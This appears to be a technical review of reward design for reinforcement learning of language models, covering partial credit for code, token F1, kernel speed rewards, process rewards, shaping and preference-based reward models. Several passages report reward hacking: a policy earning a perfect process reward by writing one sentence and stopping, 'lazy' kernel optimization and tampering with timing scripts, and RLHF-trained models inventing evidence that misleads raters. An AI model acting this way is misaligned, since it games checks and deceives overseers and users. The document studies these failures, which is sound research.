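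In one problem, the task was to replace each entry in a grid with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A program that relied on dividing enormous integers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the right method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests, so training made the policy less likely to produce it.

Repeating the classification with different instructions and a second judge gave ranges of 29% to 37% for the first figure and 22% to 42% for the second. The misranking is therefore unlikely to be specific to one judge, though it's unclear how often it reverses the updates. In most groups with both helpful and harmful programs, the best helpful program passed at least as many tests as the best harmful one. The test pass rate is a noisy measure of progress, but it isn't usually misleading.

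### What differs between the two studies

Both studies found that the test pass rate can help early in training but isn't enough on its own. They differ on whether to use it before a binary reward, most likely because their models differed in how often they succeeded without it. On HAS, the binary reward provided no learning signal until the first stage, which trained on the pass rate, produced a correct program. In Li and colleagues' experiments, binary training alone ended with about 77% of the training problems solved. The model already had plenty of successes to learn from, so a pass-rate stage had little to add.

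The HAS puzzles are also much more alike than Li and colleagues' problems. A method discovered on one puzzle applies to the other 741. Li and colleagues' problems required many different algorithms, so a rare success on a problem about graphs may not help much with one about text. The model also saw each HAS puzzle more often, about 29 times during the 450-step plateau alone, compared with about 14 times per problem in Li and colleagues' whole run.

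The tests may explain why partial credit stalled on HAS. A factory that accepts every robot passes every test where acceptance is correct. The policy can therefore earn a fair score without building a factory that checks for the pattern, and a more ambitious design earns little more until it nearly works.

On this evidence, the test pass rate is most useful when a model almost never succeeds, the problems share a method, and training switches to the binary reward once some successes appear. Neither study tested this combination on realistic programming problems. The PREPEND puzzles show that even closely related problems can be too hard.

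### Giving hard tests more weight

When every test counts equally and most are easy, a program can raise its score by passing a few more easy tests without getting any closer to handling the hard cases. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote, before training, for a large collection of problems called TACO. A test counted as easy if over 80% of the model's programs passed it. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy.

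Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight that depends on the fraction ρ of the policy's programs that pass it:

weight = e^(−2ρ) ÷ number of tests with a similar ρ

The first part favours tests that few programs pass. The division prevents a large set of easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones. The paper illustrates this with 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and 10 hard tests that 20% pass:

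| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests passed | 90 | 50 |
| Hard tests passed | 0 | 5 |
| Binary reward | 0 | 0 |
| Test pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.135 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty alone isn't enough to put B ahead, because there are ten times as many easy tests. But B may not deserve to be ahead, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes and might have passed the hard ones by luck. VeRPO's weights are based on the assumption that passing hard tests is a sign of progress, which can only be checked through training.

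Wang and colleagues trained the model to revise each program up to three times after seeing its test results. These are its scores on problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site:

| Reward | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Binary | 31.6% |
| Test pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| Tests weighted by difficulty alone | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
| Full VeRPO, which adds a binary reward | 40.4% |

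Partial credit accounts for only part of the 8.8-point gain. VeRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation and gives a larger reward for reaching a correct program in fewer revisions. Without the test scores, VeRPO still reached 34.7%, so those scores contributed a little under six points.

Codeforces also showed the largest improvement. Across all the benchmarks, VeRPO beat the binary reward by an average of 3.1 points when the model could revise its programs and 1.3 points when it had one attempt. Most of the benefit may therefore depend on revision, which Li and colleagues' experiments didn't include.

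The two studies otherwise fit together fairly well. In VeRPO's experiments, both the plain test pass rate and weighting by difficulty alone did worse than the binary reward on three of five benchmarks. Li and colleagues' unsuccessful weighting scheme was closer to weighting by difficulty alone, since it sorted tests into three levels of difficulty and didn't correct for the number of tests at each level.

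### Word overlap in place of exact match

Short factual answers allow a similar kind of partial credit. A strict grader gives 1 only if the answer matches the reference word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The usual alternative is token F1, which *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) defines with three formulas:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

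recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Marie Curie", the answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, so its token F1 is 0.8. Exact match would give this correct answer a zero. But token F1 also gives "Pierre Curie" 0.5, even though that is the wrong person. Token F1 can correct an overly strict verifier and reward a mistake in the same group of rollouts.

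Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, replaced exact match with F1 when training a 3-billion-parameter model to use search and a calculator. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was almost the same, 48.2% with F1 and 48.0% with exact match. F1 helped on factual questions, with gains of 1.2 points on HotpotQA and 1.8 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several searches. It did worse on GSM8K and on questions about financial tables, where one wrong digit can make an answer wrong even if the rest overlaps well with the correct answer.

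Their training method doesn't compare rollouts within a group, so it can learn from a question even when every attempt fails. Partial credit should matter more for a weak model trained by GRPO. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested such a model, which had 0.8 billion parameters and learned from groups of five rollouts. They compared exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formed answer as rewards, with three random seeds each.

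The untrained model scored 9.2% by exact match on seven benchmarks. The best checkpoints from the first 180 steps averaged 27.1% after training on exact match, 30.5% with F1 and 30.7% with the minimum added. Training on exact match gave the lowest score with every seed, which would happen by chance one time in 27.

Uniform groups are a plausible cause. At the start of training, about 4.5% of rollouts matched the reference exactly. If every question were equally hard, 79% of groups of five would contain no match. Jayadas and colleagues didn't record how many groups were uniform, and they acknowledge that larger groups might have worked just as well as a graded reward.

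The model trained on exact match also more often failed to finish. On questions that need several searches, 22.8% of its rollouts ended without an answer, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match model was the most accurate of the three. Under exact match, a wrong answer gets the same reward as no answer, while F1 often gives partial credit for finishing with a nearly correct answer. With longer training, one exact-match run improved from 24.9% to 31.8%, so part of its disadvantage may have been a slow start.

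*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) reports the opposite problem with larger models, which stopped answering when trained on F1. The paper attributes this to missing and wrong answers both scoring zero, so the policy settles into the easier behaviour of not answering. Subtracting 0.1 when the agent didn't search and another 0.1 when it didn't answer prevented the collapse. But the tie can't be the full explanation, because exact match also scores both cases as zero, and F1 did worse than exact match in that study until the researchers added the penalties. Jayadas and colleagues saw no such collapse with plain F1 and leave open what triggers it.

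Partial credit can also hide a drop in accuracy from a developer who watches only the reward. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's average F1 reward held steady at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

### When the score is a measurement

A program's speed is often what an engineer wants to improve, whereas a test pass rate is a proxy for correctness. Much of the work on speed in 2026 concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. A kernel has to give the right output, and among correct kernels, faster is better.

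Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, compared two ways of rewarding speed. The first gave a correct kernel its measured speed-up over torch.compile, a standard tool that optimizes such code automatically. The second used only three positive levels:

- 1 for a correct kernel
- 2 if it was also more than 5% faster than the ordinary, unoptimized code
- 3 if it beat torch.compile by more than 5% as well

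Both rewards gave incorrect kernels −1. On 250 test tasks, the two models wrote correct kernels about equally often, 96.8% of the time with the measured speed-up and 98.8% with the levels. But the levels, though a coarser reward, produced faster kernels. The model trained with them beat torch.compile on 96.8% of tasks, with an average speed-up of 2.11 times, compared with 60.4% and 1.25 times for the model trained with the measured speed-up.

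Dai and colleagues blame outliers and differences between tasks, since some kernels are much easier to speed up than others. For example, suppose four correct kernels have measured speed-ups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 20, and the last is a timing error. GRPO would give them advantages of −0.59, −0.58, −0.56 and 1.73, which nearly erases the real difference between 1.0 and 1.3 and is almost the same as for a binary reward with one success. With the three levels, the slowest kernel would score 2, assuming it beats the unoptimized code, and the others would score 3. The advantages would then be −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.58, so the timing error would bring no extra reward.

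Levels have the same drawback as a pass mark, since all kernels that reach the top level get equal scores. The experiment compared levels only with the raw ratio, so a continuous score that limits outliers might do as well or better.

Several other groups use such a score. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) adds three terms, where s is the speed-up:

reward = 0.4 if it compiles + 1 if it is correct + min(0.375 × (log₂ s)², 1.5)

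A correct kernel that is 1.1 times as fast as the baseline earns only 0.007 for speed, so small timing errors hardly matter. A twofold speed-up earns 0.375, and a speed-up of fourfold or more earns 1.5. The paper reports that results depended little on the exact cap. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) also uses a logarithm, takes the median of five timings, and gives no extra reward for speed-ups beyond 16-fold.

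These scores rank only correct programs, so they don't help when every attempt is wrong. The first method therefore rewards compiling, and the second bases its penalty for wrong output on the test pass rate. As in ordinary programming, both ways of scoring failures can rank a worse failed attempt above a better one, though a correct kernel still scores higher than an incorrect one under *AMDKernelVault*'s formula.

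Models can behave unhelpfully even when running time is measured accurately. *daVinci-kernel* (2026) describes "lazy optimization", in which a model keeps the original code or changes parts that hardly affect the running time. To discourage this, its reward includes a bonus for the share of running time spent in code the model wrote. A slower new kernel would also take up a larger share, so the reward needs a separate speed term to avoid favouring slow code.

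The speed measurements must also be reliable. Dai and colleagues cite a kernel from an earlier system, advertised as 150 times faster than the original but found to be three times slower when someone re-timed it. In their own training, they stopped the model from editing the timing scripts or calling the existing library functions it was supposed to replace. They also checked each kernel's output on five random inputs and averaged repeated timings.

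## Credit for steps along the way

A test pass rate or a measured speed scores the finished answer, and GRPO uses that score to give every token in the rollout the same advantage. It can therefore penalize a sound derivation because of a later mistake, or reinforce a pointless detour because the final answer was right. The credit assignment problem is to work out which parts of an attempt deserve credit or blame for its result.

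Averaging over many rollouts helps, because useful steps appear more often in successful attempts, but it is slow. If a step raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%, it takes about 2,000 rollouts with the step and 2,000 without it for the difference in success rate to reach twice its standard error. A process reward is meant to provide the same information sooner by scoring the steps themselves.

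### Where the scores for steps come from

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of such scores in earlier work. The oldest for language models is human labelling, in which people mark each step of a solution as right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) used it for mathematics.

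Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaced the human labels with the success rate of several continuations from each step, the same kind of estimate that VinePPO uses. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75. This needs only an answer key, but scoring 20 steps with eight continuations each takes 160 extra continuations. The third source is a language model that judges the logic of each step.

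Developers can use labels from people or rollouts to train a process reward model to score new steps. The meaning of the score depends on the labels. A model trained to find errors gives a high score to any true statement, even one that doesn't help solve the problem. A model trained on rollouts estimates the chance of eventual success, so it should give no extra credit for an unhelpful step.

### How policies exploit process reward models

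*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of open process reward models for mathematics. Skywork estimates the chance of success after each step, and its last estimate is the score for the whole solution. Qwen looks for the first error, and the lowest step score is the score for the whole solution.

Rephrasing a solution changed the average score from both by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less reliable at judging logic. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the score by only 0.07 with Qwen and 0.20 with Skywork.

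The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. With the smallest Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stop, which earned a perfect score because the reward depended on the worst step and that sentence contains no errors.

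To find out what Skywork was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average and the trained policy's scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. They therefore attribute 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% may not reflect better mathematics, because rephrasing also preserves elaborate but wrong reasoning.

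The experiment shows that a process reward can rise without any gain in accuracy. It doesn't show that an outcome reward would have done better, because the policy was so weak and the problems so hard that a binary reward might have taught it nothing either. Fu and colleagues compared the two on synthetic word problems that take eight operations to solve. A policy rewarded for correct answers solved 68.4% of the problems. Adding a judge's verdict on the logic of each segment to the reward cut accuracy to 32.9%.

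### Adding step rewards without changing the goal

In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out how to reward steps without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a function Φ, the potential, which gives each situation a number for how promising it looks. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the text so far. A step that leads from situation s to situation s′ then earns an extra reward of

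F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the rise in potential, and a step back costs as much as the step forward earned. When we add up the extra rewards over a rollout, every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the ends remain:

total extra reward = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

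All rollouts for a prompt start from the same situation. If they also end with the same potential, each gets the same total extra reward, so the ranking of policies can't change, however bad the potential is. A policy also can't increase its total extra reward by repeating a loop of states, although *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that individual steps in the loop may still earn positive rewards.

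According to *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019), an extra reward for steps must have this form to preserve the best policy in every environment. Other forms may be harmless in a particular task, but only because of how that task works.

When attempts come to an end, as a language model's do, the potential of every final situation has to be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step takes back the potential that the previous one added, and a final potential above zero would leave some of it in the total. This is a serious drawback for GRPO. Suppose a problem has four milestones and the potential is the fraction reached so far:

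| Rollout | Extra reward along the way | Extra reward at the end | Outcome reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches no milestone, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches three milestones, wrong answer | +0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaches all four, right answer | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each rollout's total equals its outcome reward, so a method that uses only the totals gets no new information from failed rollouts. A group in which every rollout fails still gives no gradient.

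Shaping can help methods that use the rewards of individual steps. If each token's credit is the sum of the rewards after it, the credit equals the outcome minus the potential at that point. In the second rollout, tokens after the third milestone get −0.75 and tokens before the first get 0, so the penalty falls on the part where a promising attempt failed. If the potential were exactly the best achievable chance of success, a good step would earn zero and a mistake would immediately earn a negative reward. VinePPO's step scores use the policy's own success rate as the potential, so they are zero when the policy never succeeds.

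To speed up learning, developers can also give up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) does this by leaving the final potential above zero, so failures that got further score higher, as they do under a test pass rate. Another option is to gradually shrink the extra rewards to zero during training, as the PIES algorithm does, according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025). The DELTA experiments removed the extra rewards all at once by switching from the test pass rate to the binary reward.

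### Progressive point matching

Fu and colleagues keep partial credit for failures but change the calculation so that no failure can earn as much as a success. Their method needs one reference solution per problem, which a language model breaks into milestones called reasoning points. The last point is the final answer. One synthetic problem includes, among irrelevant details, the facts that Pine Ridge has 4 eagles and Beverly Forest has 4 more than that. Its reasoning points are finding the 4 eagles, calculating 8 for Beverly Forest, recognizing 8 as the total number of adult animals there, and giving 8 as the answer.

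Let φ be the number of points that a rollout has reached so far. Each segment of the rollout earns the increase:

segment reward = φ(after the segment) − φ(before the segment)

Repeating a point earns nothing, and a backtrack costs nothing, because a lemma stays proved when the model tries something else.

Counting points this way would penalize a solution that takes a different route and skips some of them, so the method also uses a graph of which points depend on which. If a rollout reaches a later point, the earlier points it depends on also count as reached. Every point leads to the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the answer by any route earns full credit.

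This preserves the best policy. The segment rewards add up to the final value of φ, which lies between 0 and the number of points, n, and equals n only if the rollout reaches the answer. If some policy can always reach the answer, a policy earns the highest possible average reward, n, exactly when it always succeeds. The same policies are best under a binary outcome reward.

When no policy always succeeds, partial credit and a binary reward can rank policies differently. Suppose a problem is worth ten points. One policy always earns nine points but never solves the problem. Another solves it half the time and otherwise earns two points. The first averages 9 points and the second 6, but their average binary rewards are 0 and 0.5. Such cases are likely on very hard problems, where partial credit is most needed.

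The implementation also departs from the theory. When building the graph, the language model is instructed not to let a final answer stand in for specific derivations or case analyses, so a correct answer with little working may earn less than full credit. This discourages guessing but can also penalize a valid shortcut.

### Why credit by segment is less noisy

The update from one rollout is a noisy estimate of the direction in which training should move the policy. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of single-rollout updates. Averaging over N rollouts multiplies this ratio by √N, so if the single-rollout ratio halves, training needs four times as many rollouts to compensate.

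Fu and colleagues calculate this ratio for a task with n points, where the policy reaches each point with probability p once it has everything that point depends on. With a binary outcome reward, a fraction pⁿ of rollouts get a reward. The average update is proportional to n × pⁿ, and its standard deviation is proportional to n × √(pⁿ). The ratio is therefore proportional to √(pⁿ), which shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

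The table compares this with two ways of using the points, for a set of unrelated problems and for a chain in which every step needs the one before. It leaves out constant factors:

| Reward | Unrelated problems | Chain of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Binary outcome | √(pⁿ) | √(pⁿ) |
| Points reached, same credit for every token | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Points reached, credit only for the turn that reached them | √n | constant |

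With 20 points and p = 0.5, a binary reward needs on the order of a million rollouts for a clear update. Rewarding the whole rollout for the points it earns needs on the order of 20 rollouts, so most of the theoretical gain comes from partial credit. Crediting each turn separately helps further because luck in one turn no longer affects the credit for another.

For other patterns of dependence, the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least about 1/log n with turn-level credit, under conditions that rule out extreme cases. In one such case, where a long chain of steps suddenly unlocks many points, the ratio falls to 1/√n, which is still far better than exponential decline.

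The calculation leaves out GRPO's subtraction of the group mean. Including it would raise the middle row from 1/√n to a constant for unrelated problems, so ordinary partial credit is better than the table suggests, but it wouldn't fix the binary reward. The calculation also assumes that p is the same for every point. Real problems often have one hard step, and credit for the easy steps around it won't make that step more likely.

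### Results on long and very hard problems

In the experiments, the advantage over the binary reward grew with the length of the task. It grew faster on sets of unrelated arithmetic puzzles than on chains of matrix operations, as the theorem predicts. Both tasks have steps that a program can check.

The synthetic word problems are closer to ordinary reasoning, because a judge has to decide which points a solution has reached. The program cut each rollout into four chunks, and the judge read everything up to the end of each chunk. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved these shares of the problems after 400 million tokens of training:

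| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Binary outcome | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Judge of each segment's logic | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points, credit for the whole rollout | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, credit by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Credit by segment was the best of these methods on the two longer tasks but did slightly worse than the binary reward on the shortest. The runs in the last three rows also included the outcome reward. Without it, credit by segment reached only 6.3% on the longest problems, barely above the base model. The researchers explain that the outcome reward teaches the policy to format its answer and finish within the token limit. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, also cut the result on these problems to 7.1%.

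For very hard mathematics, they used 382 problems from the collection behind POPE, the method that puts the opening of a solution in the prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model had failed all of these in 16 attempts of up to about 8,000 tokens. They trained it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, at which it never succeeded, and then tested it with about 16,000:

| Training method | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
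| None (base model) | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO with a binary reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Judge of each segment's logic | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Points in the reference order only | 0.04% | 3.2% |
| Points without credit for shortcuts | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Progressive point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

The gain came from the points alone, because progressive point matching did not include the outcome reward here. About 95% of rollouts were usable for training, compared with 0.2% under a binary reward. Requiring the points to appear in the reference order removed nearly all of the benefit, which suggests the policy did better by finding its own routes than by copying.

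The trained model still fails more than 96% of the time, and the scores appear to come from the problems it trained on. Credit for shortcuts also mattered less with a training limit of about 8,000 tokens. The version without that credit scored 4.1% on pass@1, and the full method scored 3.9%. With that limit, the policy learned to stop early and guess, probably because success had become only just possible within it.

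On less extreme problems, the gains were mixed. A model trained on 2,287 mathematics problems solved 25.8% of them with progressive point matching and 20.3% with a binary reward. With progressive point matching, the model scored lower than with the binary reward on AIME 2025 (53.5% versus 56.0%) but higher on HMMT 2025 (37.9% versus 35.4%). The method is therefore most promising where the binary reward gives almost no signal and a solution is already available.

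### Whether step rewards are necessary

Theorists have separately studied how many attempts the best possible algorithm would need with only outcome rewards. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a fixed collection of past attempts, each with a single total score, and assume that each total is the sum of hidden rewards for the steps. An algorithm can then look for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from the totals on enough receipts.

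With H steps and N recorded attempts, the error in judging a policy from these inferred rewards is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(number of candidate reward functions) ÷ N)

C measures how well the data cover the decisions of the policy under study. For each pair of situation and action, we divide how often the policy produces it by how often it appears in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. When C is small, any decision the policy makes often also appears reasonably often in the data, but the data don't need to include the policy's whole sequence of decisions.

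Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices each, and the data come from random choices. The full sequence of right choices appears only once in about a million attempts, but each right choice appears in half the attempts, so C is only 2. When coverage is good, outcome rewards need more data than step rewards by a factor that grows as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any larger gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

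This condition is harder to meet with language models. If the situation is all the text so far, two derivations of the same lemma lead to different situations, and covering the last step means covering the whole sequence. The condition becomes realistic only if different texts that establish the same facts count as one situation. Reasoning points depend on the same assumption.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that coverage isn't enough when the outcome is all-or-nothing. If the score is a sum, getting within ε of the best policy takes about H⁴/ε² attempts with outcome labels, a factor of H more than the lower limit of H³/ε² for step labels. If the score is 1 only when every step succeeds, any algorithm may need on the order of 2^H attempts, even when C is at most 2.

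In the 20-step task, nearly all the recorded attempts contain at least one wrong choice and score zero, and a zero doesn't reveal which choice was wrong. If the score counted the correct choices, each attempt would give evidence about every step. The binary reward on a long task is all-or-nothing, so the favourable results for sums don't apply to it directly. The base model barrier is a similar reason for caution when a policy starts near chance.

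*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can make new attempts. It assumes coverability, meaning that one fixed mixture of situations and actions could cover every policy the learner might try, so the policies can't all lead to completely different places. If this holds and an attempt's score is the sum of its step rewards, learning from outcome rewards takes only about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, where H is the number of steps in an attempt.

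They also construct a two-step task in which the reward for each step depends on d unknown numbers through a simple formula. With step rewards, about d²/ε² attempts are enough, but with only the total, the number needed grows exponentially with d. Learning from the total alone is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is flat almost everywhere, so most attempts give no hint of where to look next. Even a short task can therefore need step rewards if the total hides information that the separate rewards would provide.

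These results are about ideal algorithms, some of which take too much computation to run, while the signal-to-noise theorem is about the updates that labs use in practice. GRPO doesn't infer hidden step rewards from past attempts, so it can need step rewards even where an ideal algorithm wouldn't.

Jia and colleagues prove that a step's advantage, meaning how much it improves the expected result under any chosen policy, is a safe process reward, whereas the expected result itself can mislead. Suppose every step of a rollout leaves a 50% chance of success. A reward of 0.5 per step would give the policy more reward for adding steps, while a reward for improvement would give it nothing for them.

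### Finding the credit inside a judge

All the methods so far need an answer key, a reference solution or labels for steps. Open-ended answers, such as medical advice, usually have none of these, but a judge can still decide whether the whole answer meets a criterion. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides that verdict among the answer's tokens.

The judge reads the answer and outputs "True" or "False" for one criterion. Inside the judge, each token of the answer is a list of numbers, its embedding. A single backward pass through the network shows how a small change in each embedding would affect the probability of the verdict. Multiplying this gradient by the embedding gives an estimate, b, of how much the token contributed. The method then turns these estimates into positive shares that add up to 1:

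token reward = answer's reward × e^(b/τ) ÷ sum of e^(b/τ) over all tokens

The setting τ controls how strongly the credit concentrates on a few tokens. If the criterion is that a reply tells a parent when to see a doctor, most of the reward should go to the sentence that says so, and little to the greeting.

The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method needs no stronger model. Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on two medical and two scientific question sets, and two larger models graded the results. Grad2Reward beat a version of GRPO that gives each answer a single score in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. For the smallest model on HealthBench, the score rose from 32.2 to 39.5 with GRPO and to 44.5 with Grad2Reward. Grad2Reward also reached GRPO's best level in just over half as many training steps. It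 beat RuscaRL, a stronger method that uses the criteria to guide exploration, in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Replacing the small judge with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the HealthBench score only to 45.9. On five of six mathematics tests, Grad2Reward matched or beat three methods based on process reward models, though it led by only one problem on the 2025 AIME.

The method helps assign credit within an answer but adds no information about how good the answer is. If every answer in a group fails every criterion, all the token rewards are zero. The shares also explain the judge's verdict, which may be wrong, so a confident phrase that persuades the judge gets the credit. Because every share is positive, even a token that counted against a favourable verdict receives a small reward.

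The way the method computes advantages may also introduce a bias. Each token's credit is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer, so it shrinks as the answer goes on. The method compares every token's credit with one average for the whole group. In a group of equally good answers with evenly spread rewards, tokens in the first half get positive advantages and tokens in the second half get negative ones. Comparing tokens only with others at a similar position would avoid this, and would show how much of the gain comes from the judge's gradients.

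## Reward models trained on human preferences

Grad2Reward can divide a judgment of an answer among its tokens, but a person or a model still has to make that judgment. For open-ended tasks, developers have mostly relied on people's preferences. They show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choice. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters can often tell which of two summaries is better even if they couldn't justify a particular score for either.

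The resulting reward is graded, so it can rank both failed and good answers. Whether the ranking helps depends on whether people prefer the answers that are actually better and on how far apart the scores are.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

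P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices likelier, by minimizing

loss = −log P(the rater's choice)

Suppose one reply scores 2.0 and another 1.0, so the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first reply and 1.31 if the rater picks the second. Either way, the update raises the chosen reply's score and lowers the other's, but it is 2.7 times as strong when the rater picks the second. Most pairs get only one or a few labels, so the model has to estimate the probabilities by generalizing across similar pairs.

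The model's prediction of which reply a rater will prefer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both doesn't change the prediction, so zero has no special meaning and no score marks an acceptable answer. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the loss also doesn't determine how scores on one prompt relate to scores on another. GRPO still works, because it subtracts the group's mean from each score. But a developer can't tell from the scores whether the highest-scoring answer in a group is right or just the least wrong.

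### What the score leaves out

The gap between two scores reflects how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, which can be very different from how much the difference matters. Suppose two replies about a child's fever differ only in a spelling mistake, and 99% of raters prefer the one without it. The formula gives a gap of 4.6. If two other replies differ only in the dose of medicine, and just 60% of raters choose the one with the right dose because most don't check it, the gap is 0.41. Correcting the spelling therefore raises the policy's reward about 11 times as much as correcting the dose.

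Raters may have strong or weak preferences, but the plain formula uses only which response they preferred. Some developers also ask raters how much better the preferred response is. Meta did this for Llama 2 and trained the reward model to leave a larger gap between the two scores when the preference was clearer.

The formula also has no outcome for ties, so a developer has to discard them or count each as half a win for both answers. Counting them as half-wins trains the model to give both answers the same score, which is also what it learns from a pair that splits raters evenly. The scores then don't distinguish two nearly identical answers from two that raters strongly disagree about.

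If 60% of raters like short answers and 40% like long ones, the short answer scores 0.41 higher. A policy that maximizes the score writes short answers for everyone, and the score does not show that long answers would have served a large minority better.

### When people prefer wrong answers

A preference is good evidence of correctness when raters can check the answer, and weaker evidence when they must judge it by how it looks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite three studies from 2023 in which people approved flawed answers because they were assertive (Hosking and colleagues), agreed with the user (Sharma and colleagues), or were long (Kabir and colleagues). Kabir and colleagues found mistakes in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to a set of programming questions, and participants overlooked the mistakes 39% of the time.

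Wen and colleagues then tested what happens when such judgments become a training target. Their 7-billion-parameter models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, and people judged the results before and after RLHF. Raters had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own tests. On both tasks, training hardly changed how often the model was right:

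| Task and training reward | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

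Each reading question had two possible answers, so the raters' error rate of 58.5% was worse than chance. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. Raters who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the errors.

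The raters had three minutes to judge a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read. Even before training, they were wrong about 40% of the time. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how raters would do with enough time. Time pressure doesn't explain everything, though, because the judgments behind the second reward model came from people with no time limit.

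Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two tests that most programs passed. They chose this rule because their raters also relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Its results correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as strongly as the raters' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Training on this binary, automatically computed reward still led the model to write bad code that people accepted. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the raters thought of but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

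When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's mistakes misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the gap between the reward and correctness, since the rest of the training method could improve the model.

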